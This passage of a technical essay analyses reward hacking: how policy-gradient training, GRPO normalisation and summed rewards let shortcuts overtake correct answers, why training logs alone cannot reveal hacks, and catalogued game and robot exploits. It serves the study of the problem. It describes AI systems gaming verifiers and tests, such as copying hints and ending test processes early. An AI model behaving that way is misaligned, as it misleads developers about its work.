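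At the start, the shortcut's logit rises at a rate of 0.072 and the correct answer's at 0.018. The ratio of the shortcut's probability to the correct answer's is $e^{\theta_H-\theta_G}$, so it grows, which further widens the gap between the two rates.

We can work out the final proportions using two quantities that stay constant during training. Dividing the first rate by the second gives $d\theta_H/d\theta_G = e^{\theta_H}/e^{\theta_G}$, which rearranges to $e^{-\theta_H}d\theta_H = e^{-\theta_G}d\theta_G$, so the difference $e^{-\theta_H} - e^{-\theta_G}$ is constant. If each logit starts at the logarithm of its probability, this difference is $12.5 - 50 = -37.5$. The sum of the three logits is also constant, because the three rates add up to zero. These two constants and the share of responses that earns reward determine the whole policy.

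| Responses rewarded | Shortcuts | Correct answers | Shortcuts per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4 |
| 50% | 45.4% | 4.6% | 10 |
| 90% | 86.8% | 3.2% | 27 |
| 99% | 97.9% | 1.1% | 88 |

The share of correct answers more than doubles at first, to 4.7% when about 58% of responses earn reward. It then falls below its starting value while the reward keeps rising. This is overoptimisation, even though the shortcut never earned more than the correct answer. Correct answers get stuck because the constant keeps $e^{-\theta_G}$ from falling below 37.5, however far $\theta_H$ rises, so $\theta_G$ can rise only slightly above its starting value.

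If the starting shares are reversed, with 8% correct answers and 2% shortcuts, the same calculation ends with 97.9% correct answers. If the shares start equal, they stay equal. So "easiest to reach" in this example means only "most common at the start".

The result also depends on the update rule. A *natural gradient* method measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not its parameters. For a softmax policy, this removes the factors $p_H$ and $p_G$ from the rates, so both logits rise at the same speed and the ratio stays at 4 to 1. When 99% of responses earn reward, 79.2% of all responses are shortcuts and 19.8% are correct. Developers mostly train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter separately, so neither case matches practice exactly.

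Individual responses compete here, rather than categories of response, so a shortcut that always takes the same form can overtake correct answers that were four times as common. Suppose correct answers start at 8%, split evenly among 100 wordings of 0.08% each, while the shortcut is a single response at 2%. When 99% of responses earn reward, the shortcut makes up about 68% of responses and all the correct answers together about 31%. This effect should be weaker in a real network, because different wordings of one solution share most of the computation behind them, so reinforcing one also makes the others more likely.

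### When the hacked share grows

A language model doesn't have a separate logit for each response, so every update changes parameters that affect many responses at once. Moya and colleagues derive a growth condition for this case. They divide responses into correct ones, rejected ones and *hacks*, which are all incorrect responses that the verifier accepts. The leap-year function that is wrong only about 1900 would count as a hack.

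Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. Let $q$ be the hacked share. Under exact gradient flow, the hacked share grows if and only if

$$\underbrace{(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} \;+\; \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}} \;>\; 0$$

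*Hack bias* is how strongly existing hacks promote further hacks. It is never negative, and when the directions are held fixed, it increases with the hacked share, so an increase in hacking can cause further increases.

*Correctness-to-hack leakage* is positive when learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to correct responses. Suppose most failed attempts at the leap-year task don't define a function with the right name. Training on correct programs teaches the policy to define one. That may be enough for a lookup table to work, but the full rule also needs the right logic. The hacked share grows however small it is if leakage is positive, but only above some threshold if leakage is negative.

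In the softmax example the leakage is always −1 and the bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only when more than half of the rewarded responses are hacks. This agrees with the table, where the share started at 0.8. The threshold differs for other policies. Moya and colleagues trained a simple policy in which responses share features, and the hacked share grew even though it started at 30% of accepted responses.

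A growing hacked share doesn't always reduce the number of correct answers, because the total number of accepted responses is growing as well. Correctness falls only when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is what correct answers lose as the mix shifts towards hacks, and the right side is what they gain from rising acceptance. In the same experiments, correctness fell from the start when hacks made up half of the accepted responses. It rose and then fell when the hacked share started at 30%, and it rose throughout the recorded training when the share started at 10%.

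Moya and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task where it had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were right, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised the verifier's acceptance rate on test prompts to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of responses were correct.

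In the softmax example, equal starting shares would have stayed equal. Here, copying became strongly dominant after equal numbers of demonstrations of each behaviour, probably because copying a hint is simpler to learn than applying the rules. The comparison isn't exact, since the model may not have produced both behaviours equally often when GRPO began.

The condition describes only the current policy, and the directions change as the policy does, so it can't predict a whole training run. It also assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response. The analysis doesn't cover changes to the verifier or the reference policy between rounds, which caused much of the growth described in the previous section.

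### What the training record cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't determine from a training run's logs alone whether any accepted responses are wrong, even if the logs include all the prompts, responses, verifier decisions, probabilities and gradients.

The proof compares two situations with the same verifier. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some accepted responses are hacks. The leap-year lookup table is a hack if the developer wants a function for all years, but correct if the developer only needs the four years in the tests. What the developer wants doesn't enter the training computation, so with the same random choices, the policy samples the same responses and receives the same rewards and updates in both situations. A monitor that reads only the training record therefore raises an alarm equally often in both, which means its detection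 rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that some accepted responses are hacks isn't enough to identify them from the record. If every accepted correct response were relabelled a hack and every hack relabelled correct, the record would stay the same. So for any accepted response, the monitor's guess is wrong at least half the time under one of the two labellings. Developers also can't use the record alone to steer training away from hacks, because an update that reduces hacks under one labelling reduces correct responses under the other. Adding a KL penalty doesn't help, because it depends only on the policy and the reference policy, which are the same under both labellings.

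These limits apply to guarantees that hold for every possible labelling. A reviewer who knows the calendar can read the lookup table and see that it's wrong, because knowledge of the task rules out most labellings. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out catching such errors by reading the logs. It does apply to dashboards, since a smooth reward curve, a stable KL divergence and well-behaved gradients can all occur while a policy mostly cheats. Moya and colleagues then correct training with audits, which reveal whether particular accepted responses are right.

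### Competition among several reward signals

Developers often add several rewards together, such as one for correctness, one for format and one for brevity. Each reward then reduces the influence of the others on each update.

Under a natural gradient, each signal's average rises at a rate equal to its covariance with the total reward. For signal $i$ this is

$$\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\text{Cov}(R_i,R_j)$$

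where $\sigma_i^2$ is the signal's own variance across samples. A signal that is the same for every response has no variance and no influence. For a pass-or-fail signal that a fraction $u$ of responses satisfy, the variance is $u(1-u)$. If half the responses are short enough to earn a brevity reward, its variance is 0.25. If 1% are correct, the variance of the correctness reward is 0.0099. With no correlation between the two, brevity rises about 25 times as fast.

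These figures change if the signals are correlated. If no short response is ever correct, the covariance in the example is −0.005, which halves the pull of correctness to 0.0049 and barely changes that of brevity. *CorrGRPO* (2026) makes the corresponding point about GRPO's normalisation, where the variance of the total reward includes the covariances between signals.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for GRPO. With large groups and uncorrelated signals, the correlation between a signal and the advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the signal and $\sigma$ is that of the total reward. In the example, this gives 0.98 for brevity and 0.20 for correctness.

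In one experiment, three small models learned to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model returned simplified English, which contains no difficult Japanese words and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate judge model preferred the trained Llama model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. The other two models also lost accuracy, but the judge still preferred their translations overall, so the imbalance between the rewards didn't always make the translations worse.

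Ichihara and colleagues address this by normalising each signal separately before adding them, which gives every signal a similar influence. The judge then preferred the trained model in all three cases. *GDPO* (2026) proposes a similar remedy for a different reason. Adding the rewards before normalising gives the same advantage to any combinations with equal totals, so a correct long answer can get the same advantage as a wrong short one.

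The same competition may occur within the single score given by a learned reward model. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue that training on a single score can end up optimising only the quality the score is most sensitive to. They replaced the single score with a three-part preference model and normalised each part. Their trained model had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on a standard chat benchmark, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size. The reward model and the normalisation both changed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the normalisation contributed.

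Variance alone doesn't explain why one signal would take over completely. The figures above are absolute gains; relative to its starting level, the rarer signal rises faster when the two are uncorrelated (0.0099 is 99% of 0.01, while 0.25 is 50% of 0.5). Once nearly all responses are short, brevity has little variance left, so learning should shift to correctness, provided the policy still produces some correct answers.

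### Reliability can beat a head start

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, based on how reliably each behaviour earns reward. In their model, one action always earns a secondary reward such as brevity, while another aims at the main reward but sometimes fails. The two rewards count equally towards the total. The researchers prove that, in this setting, GRPO's average update leads to the secondary behaviour from any starting policy, provided the two rewards don't always come together.

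In one calculation, the honest action started with a probability of 45% and the easy one with 5%. The honest action earned some reward 91% of the time and the easy one always did. The honest action first became more common, as in the three-response example with honest work ahead. But the effect of the small difference in average reward accumulated, and after about 10,000 updates the easy action had reached 99%. When both actions are equally reliable, whichever is more common at the start comes to dominate, as in the softmax example.

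A head start therefore decides the outcome only between behaviours with equal average rewards. If the averages differ, the policy eventually settles on the behaviour that is rewarded more reliably, though this can take a long time. In one of Li and colleagues' other cases, it took a million updates. Their model also assumes a constant success rate for honest attempts, whereas training is supposed to raise it. If a policy learns to solve nearly every problem, the shortcut loses most of its advantage.

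Their language-model experiments suggest that takeover can nevertheless happen quickly. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with equal rewards for correct answers and for responses under 200 tokens. They measured pass@4, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts. With correctness as the only reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.481. With the two rewards added together, it ended at 0.138, about where it had started, and its responses shrank to an average of nine tokens, just enough for a guess. Normalising each reward separately, as Ichihara and colleagues recommend, gives the two equal influence, but the score was still only 0.151 because the length reward was so much easier to satisfy.

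### How group normalisation magnifies a rare success

When $K$ of $n$ responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation gives each success an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-K}{K}}$$

In a group of 16 responses, GRPO gives a single success an advantage of 3.87, but if eight responses succeed, each gets 1.0. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, these advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5. The division therefore gives a rare success almost four times the weight of a common one, instead of about twice.

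When $K$ of $n$ attempts at a question succeed, the positive advantages add up to $\sqrt{K(n-K)}$. With 16 attempts, the total is 3.87 for one success and 8 for eight, so a question with one success doesn't produce a larger update overall. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) likewise finds, in a simplified analysis, that GRPO's gradient is largest when half the responses succeed. For shortcuts, the weight on each success matters more than the total. Suppose the policy solves an easy problem honestly in 15 of 16 attempts, and its only success in 16 attempts at a hard problem is a shortcut. Each honest solution gets an advantage of 0.26, while the shortcut gets 3.87, as much as all fifteen honest solutions combined.

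Normalisation can also cancel the weights that developers assign to different rewards. Suppose correctness is worth 0.9 and brevity 0.1. On a problem that the policy can't yet solve, the only rewards in the group are 0 and 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so a short wrong answer gets the same advantage as if brevity were worth 1. Li and colleagues use this effect to explain why lower weights delay a takeover but don't reliably prevent it.

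They tested the weights with an artificial flaw in the grader that rewarded any negative final answer. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-1.7B ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time, while the larger Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy. This fits the explanation, since fewer problems are unsolvable for a stronger model, but two models are little evidence. Normalisation isn't necessary for a takeover, because with equal weights both models also collapsed under a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division.

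### A shortcut that works on every task

The negative-answer experiment also tests whether training favours the behaviour that is more common at the start. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers only 0.7% of the time. Its pass@4 of 0.140 implies that at least 3.5% of its individual answers were correct, so correct answers were at least five times as common as negative ones. Negative answers still took over completely when the two rewards had equal weight, and pass@4 fell to 0.026.

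One reason the network learned to answer with negative numbers is that every negative answer earned the reward. Another is that this habit works on every problem. Updates from all the problems change the same network, so every problem reinforces the habit, while whatever is specific to one problem's solution is reinforced only by that problem.

Suppose a policy solves each of 1,000 programming problems honestly 2% of the time, and each honest solution has its own logit. A trick that ends the test process early works on every problem but appears in only 0.01% of rollouts, and it has one logit shared across all the problems. Averaged over the whole set, the update to the trick's logit is proportional to 0.0001, while the update to each honest logit is proportional to 0.02/1,000, or 0.00002. The trick's logit therefore rises five times as fast, although the honest solution is 200 times as common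 on any given problem. With 16 rollouts per problem, the trick should appear an average of 1.6 times in each pass through the set, and each appearance raises the same logit.

This exaggerates the difference, because honest programming also relies on skills that carry over between problems, such as reasoning about loops. Still, developers who estimate a shortcut's risk from how often it appears on each problem may miss one that is rare on every problem but works on all of them. Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate the effects of breadth and reliability, because negative answers had both.

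### Simplicity bias in supervised networks

Researchers studied a similar tendency in image classifiers before they studied it in language models. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. One of their examples is a network that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach because it has learned to use the background.

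In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues tested this on images where they knew which feature was simpler. Each image had a handwritten zero or one above a photograph of a car or a truck, and either the digit or the photograph was enough to determine the label. The trained networks relied almost entirely on the digit. When the researchers randomised the digits, accuracy fell to about chance, even though the photographs still identified the class.

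Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) described a mechanism for this in *Gradient Starvation*. Once a network classifies the training examples correctly using one feature, the error becomes small, leaving little gradient for learning the other features. Much the same happens in reinforcement learning. Every rate in the softmax example contains the factor $1-p$, so learning nearly stops when almost all responses earn reward. After a shortcut has brought the pass rate close to 100%, the reward creates almost no pressure to replace it with honest work.

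Later research suggests that simplicity alone doesn't determine which features a network uses. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues (2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it from the input. Nonlinear networks sometimes relied on the feature that was easier to extract even when it was less predictive. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that networks that rely on an image's background have often learned the relevant features of the object too. Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced dataset was enough to make the networks use those features. If the same holds for language models, a policy that has settled on a shortcut may still be able to do the task honestly, and its low rate of correct answers may understate what it can do.

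The analogy is limited because a reinforcement learning policy produces its own data, while a supervised network sees the same labelled examples however it behaves. The harder feature therefore stays in the supervised network's data, but as a policy's correct answers become rarer, training has fewer of them to reinforce. For this reason, Li and colleagues call their result an "on-policy analogue of shortcut learning".

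### Turner's objection

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward in policy-gradient training controls how strongly an update reinforces the computations that led to an action. Reward isn't presented to the agent as a goal, and the agent needn't come to want it. On this account, the algorithm doesn't survey the possible behaviours and pick one, although phrases like "training looks for the easiest way to score" suggest that it does. If the agent never tries some high-reward behaviour, the reward for that behaviour has no effect on what it learns.

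The update equation at the start of this section supports Turner on this point, so the selection claim has to be narrower. Training can favour the easiest rewarded behaviour only among the behaviours the policy samples. The existence of an easy exploit isn't evidence that training will find it. A policy that exploits its tests also doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal, since reinforcing a few habits that happened to pass would produce the same behaviour.

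The narrower claim still mostly holds, because none of the mechanisms above requires a search. In the softmax example, shortcuts go from 8% to 98% only because the policy keeps sampling them and training keeps reinforcing them. Turner's description arguably makes the role of the starting policy clearer than a description in terms of optimisation does.

The apparent disagreement between him and Li and colleagues is mostly about how rare a behaviour is, how many rollouts the developers draw, and how long they train. In their theorem, the more reliable behaviour wins from any starting policy, as if training had searched for it. The theorem concerns the average update, in which even a one-in-a-billion response gets a tiny push at every step. Actual training works from finite samples, so such a response gets no push until it is sampled. At 0.7%, negative answers were easily common enough to be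 sampled.

Turner's argument is about the training algorithm and leaves open whether the policy itself searches. Within a single rollout, a reasoning model can work out how the tests operate and try several ways to pass them, so it may produce exploits that would almost never appear by chance. When one succeeds, the update reinforces the whole rollout, including the steps in which the model looked for a way around the tests.

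## Evidence from games, simulators and robots

The best-known examples of reward hacking come from agents in games and simulators, where the reward is often only a few lines of code. According to the previous section, training can settle on a shortcut because it yields more reward than the intended behaviour, because it yields reward more reliably, or because the agent finds it first. The details of a case often show which of these happened.

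### Four cases

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The point of the game is to finish the race quickly, but the agent was rewarded for its score, which depends on hitting targets along the route and not on progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it came back. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average.

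OpenAI reports that circling earned more than finishing the course normally could, so even a perfect maximiser of the score would not have raced. The case shows that the reward was wrong, but it can't show whether training prefers easy behaviour, even if circling looks like the easy option.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When only a finished stack earned reward, the agents learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. In the published version, reaching the brick earns 0.125, lifting it at least 3 cm above the table earns 0.25, and stacking it earns 1.

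An early version of this brick-stacking reward led the agent to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. Another agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the lifting reward before the stacking reward began.

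Popov and colleagues don't report the full reward function for the run with the flipped brick. If its proportions were similar to the published version's, the reward for stacking was four times the reward for flipping, and the agent flipped the brick because it had learned how to flip it but not how to stack it. Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. When episodes started from random points along a successful attempt, all the agents learned the whole task within a million steps from the stacking reward alone. With the same reward, agents had learned nothing when every episode started with both bricks on the table.

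The third case comes from NetHack, a dungeon game. *Motif* (2023) had an agent search for a character called the Oracle, more than five levels down. The agent received a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle and a second reward learned from a Llama 2 model's judgements about which of the game's messages were preferable. With both rewards, it succeeded in about 30% of games, although it almost never went past the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until that monster looked like the Oracle, which counted as success because the program checked only appearance.

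This exploit was easier than the descent, but it still required the agent to survive for thousands of turns, and an agent trained on the task reward alone never found it. The agent could also learn the descent. When the researchers changed the task so that a hallucinated Oracle didn't count, their method still performed well, though with a lower success rate. The case therefore comes close to showing selection, in which training favoured the more reliable of two learnable behaviours. But the result was fragile, because rewording the prompt behind the second reward, with almost no change in meaning, made the agent learn the intended route instead.

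*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes from researchers. In one, teams of agents fought small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and were rewarded for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that regenerate. The agents stopped killing these units and instead let the shields recover so they could damage them again. This earned more reward than winning, much as circling did in the boat race.

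The other anecdote comes from experiments without the damage reward. Rewards rose steadily, but the agents had only learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. Unlike the shield trick, this shortcut doesn't depend on extra reward for the wrong thing. Leaving the area is also much simpler to learn than coordinated combat, which makes this the clearest example of an easily learned shortcut among the four cases. The account doesn't include win rates, so the built-in AI may also have won more reliably than the agents could.

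### What a catalogue can establish

Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 such cases by 2020. Their variety shows that no single kind of reward causes the problem. Some agents exploited a badly chosen score, and others exploited a bug in the physics engine. In another case, a robot hand was trained to grasp an object using people's comparisons of video clips. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. This case is the closest to RLHF because the reward came from human judgements.

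But we can't tell from a catalogue how often any of this happens. Dharna et al. asked colleagues for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and nobody sends in a story about an agent that learned to stack bricks as intended. Without a count of the uneventful training runs, the 60 cases are compatible with reward hacking in most projects or in very few.

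Stories also change as people retell them. Dharna and colleagues give the NetHack agent's success rate as 40%, but the original paper reports about 30%. They also describe CoastRunners as an Atari game, although OpenAI ran it in its own Universe software. Krakovna and colleagues made the brick-flipping story one of their main examples, but the paper it comes from describes it in part of one sentence. None of this makes the cases doubtful, but it limits how much anyone should conclude from their finer details.

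### Does a stronger optimiser hack more?

Krakovna and colleagues also argued that a better algorithm might find a loophole that a worse one would miss, but they had no experiment to support this. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested the idea systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated COVID epidemic, a simulator of insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward.

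| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No |
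| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. True reward fell in five of the nine cases as proxy reward rose. In four of those five, it fell sharply at a particular network size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*.

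One of these transitions occurred in a simulation of cars joining a motorway from a ramp, with average speed as the proxy. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute. A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this behaviour.

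A weak correlation between proxy and true reward doesn't explain these results. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation early in training and again when proxy reward was highest. It was lower the second time but still high in most cases, including several where the true reward fell. This agrees with Laidlaw and colleagues' later theory.

Besides increasing network size, the researchers tried three other ways to make an agent stronger, each in a single environment. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though the proxy had seemed harmless when only network size varied. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly constant. In the epidemic simulation, more accurate information about infections lowered the true reward slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy. Only the Riverraid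 result fits the earlier definition of overoptimisation.

In the claim that strong optimisation favours shortcuts, "strong" can mean a more capable policy or more training of the same policy. Most of the evidence from Pan and colleagues concerns capability, and only the Riverraid experiment varied the amount of training.

The five falls in true reward also differ in kind. Stopping a car on a ramp is clearly a failure. In the epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse only on political cost, which the proxy left out. The larger insulin networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so the treatment cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. Many patients would prefer that treatment. These two policies did well on what the proxy rewarded, and it would be hard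 to call either a shortcut. However, the table misses at least one exploit, in which some Riverraid agents used a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

The researchers deliberately wrote flawed proxies, so five out of nine isn't a rate either. The abrupt drops need more support than the general trend does. The researchers averaged each policy's reward over many rollouts, which measures that policy well but doesn't show how much a second training run at the same size would differ.

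Later work has reproduced part of this. Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic and insulin experiments, described earlier, also produced hacking, but they compared penalties, not network sizes, so they support the existence of the exploits but provide little evidence about the transitions. The networks in the 2022 experiments were also tiny by present standards. The small policy used as the safe example in the average-speed task had one layer of four hidden units. A threshold at that scale can't be used to predict where one might occur in a language model.

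I think the more interesting result concerns the word "easiest".

Stopping a car is simple, but the smaller networks didn't settle on it. The larger ones did because it scored higher. In the brick-stacking experiments, the agents got stuck on an easy behaviour until better starting points let them find the one that earned the most reward. These results suggest that stronger optimisation moves an agent away from whatever it found first and towards whatever scores highest. This helps when the intended behaviour scores highest, but does harm when an exploit does.

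### One reward and one training run

These results are weak evidence about repeated training rounds, because most of these agents started from random weights and trained once on one fixed reward. They inherited no behavior from an earlier model and produced no training data for a later one.

A few projects went through several versions of a task. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, which Dharna and colleagues recount, two teams of agents competed in a simulated playground. At first the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. After these changes, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the corners of the playground.

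The sequence shows that removing one exploit doesn't prevent the search from finding another. This resembles what developers of language models face when they patch one loophole and find another. It isn't accumulation, though, because riding on boxes isn't a stronger form of running away. The collection also doesn't report that any agent kept its weights after a repair, and a fresh agent could have found the new exploits just as well.

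In one case, the starting policy visibly affected whether an agent learned a shortcut. An OpenAI agent for Minecraft first learned from videos of human players, and RL then rewarded it for obtaining certain items. By clicking on an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment, the agent could make the item appear in the inventory without crafting it. The item was useless, but it still earned reward. An agent that started from the general video-trained model learned this trick and failed to make even a wooden pickaxe. An agent that started from a version trained on the first few minutes of human games, when players make their basic tools, did not learn it.

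According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers hypothesized that the agents' results differed because the second agent already had a stronger tendency to craft items properly. The softmax example in the previous section would predict this, since the reward was the same and only the starting policy differed. However, the two starting models may also have differed in other ways.

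## Experiments with a simulated true reward over several rounds

True reward is harder to measure over several rounds with a language model than in a simulator, because it depends on what people would think of each response, and asking people at every stage of every run is expensive. Researchers usually substitute a large reward model, the *gold* model, and define its score as the true reward. They have the gold model compare pairs of responses, train a smaller reward model (the *proxy*) on those comparisons, and optimise a policy against the proxy.

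### True reward in a single round

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this design to measure how true reward changes as optimisation moves a policy away from its starting point. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and held back a tenth for validation.

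They optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n* sampling, leaves the policy's weights alone, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

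where a reward of 0 is the starting policy's average. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at the starting level at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats) and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

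One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters. From 10 responses, the proxy picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model, whose scores count as the truth here. From 100 responses, it picked one about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge.

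Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before true reward fell. In RL, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as proxies grew, so true reward peaked later and higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

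The general pattern has held up with other methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Under the paper's theoretical bound, doubling the gain requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

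But Aouad and colleagues fixed the comparison pairs in advance, and they selected and reweighted responses without training a policy. Their law therefore doesn't cover the main reason for working in rounds, which is to collect new comparisons of the updated policy's responses.

### What the curves predict for several rounds

Gao and colleagues didn't run several rounds, but they worked out what their RL formula would imply. Suppose developers split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new proxy at the start of each. One round then gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and all $k$ together gain

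$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The last term, $\beta d \log k$, is the benefit of retraining the proxy. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a single round over a distance of 7.4 ends with no gain, and stopping it at the best point would have gained only 1.4. Four rounds over the same distance would gain 5.1. If the proxy reward stays fixed, several rounds have the same effect as one longer round.

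The $\alpha$ term doesn't improve with more rounds. Gao and colleagues attribute part of it to ordinary noise in the proxy, which makes the proxy overrate the responses it ranks highest, and the new proxy has this noise too. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to the policy producing responses unlike those the proxy learned from, a problem that new comparisons can fix.

The calculation assumes that every new proxy is as good as the first, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, and that the distances can be added together. It also predicts unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds, so it must fail when rounds are short enough. Constant coefficients are doubtful if the policy has already deteriorated when a new round begins.

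### Four rounds in AlpacaFarm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran an experiment missing from earlier work, measuring several rounds of training against a simulated true reward. They used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of 52,000 instructions for studying training with simulated feedback. Their policy was an instruction-tuned version of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the gold model, which supplied the simulated true reward, had 7 billion.

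In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new proxy on these choices, always from the same initial checkpoint, and then optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps they measured both rewards on 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds per arrangement, except for one that had four.

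They varied three choices:

- **Preference data.** The new proxy learned from the latest round's comparisons only, from all rounds' comparisons pooled together, or from a sample of all rounds that kept the total constant.
- **Reward models.** The policy trained against the latest proxy, against the mean or the minimum of all proxies so far, or against a single proxy made by averaging their weights.
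- **Starting policy.** Each round started from the instruction-tuned model, from the last round's policy, or from a mixture of the last round's starting and final weights.

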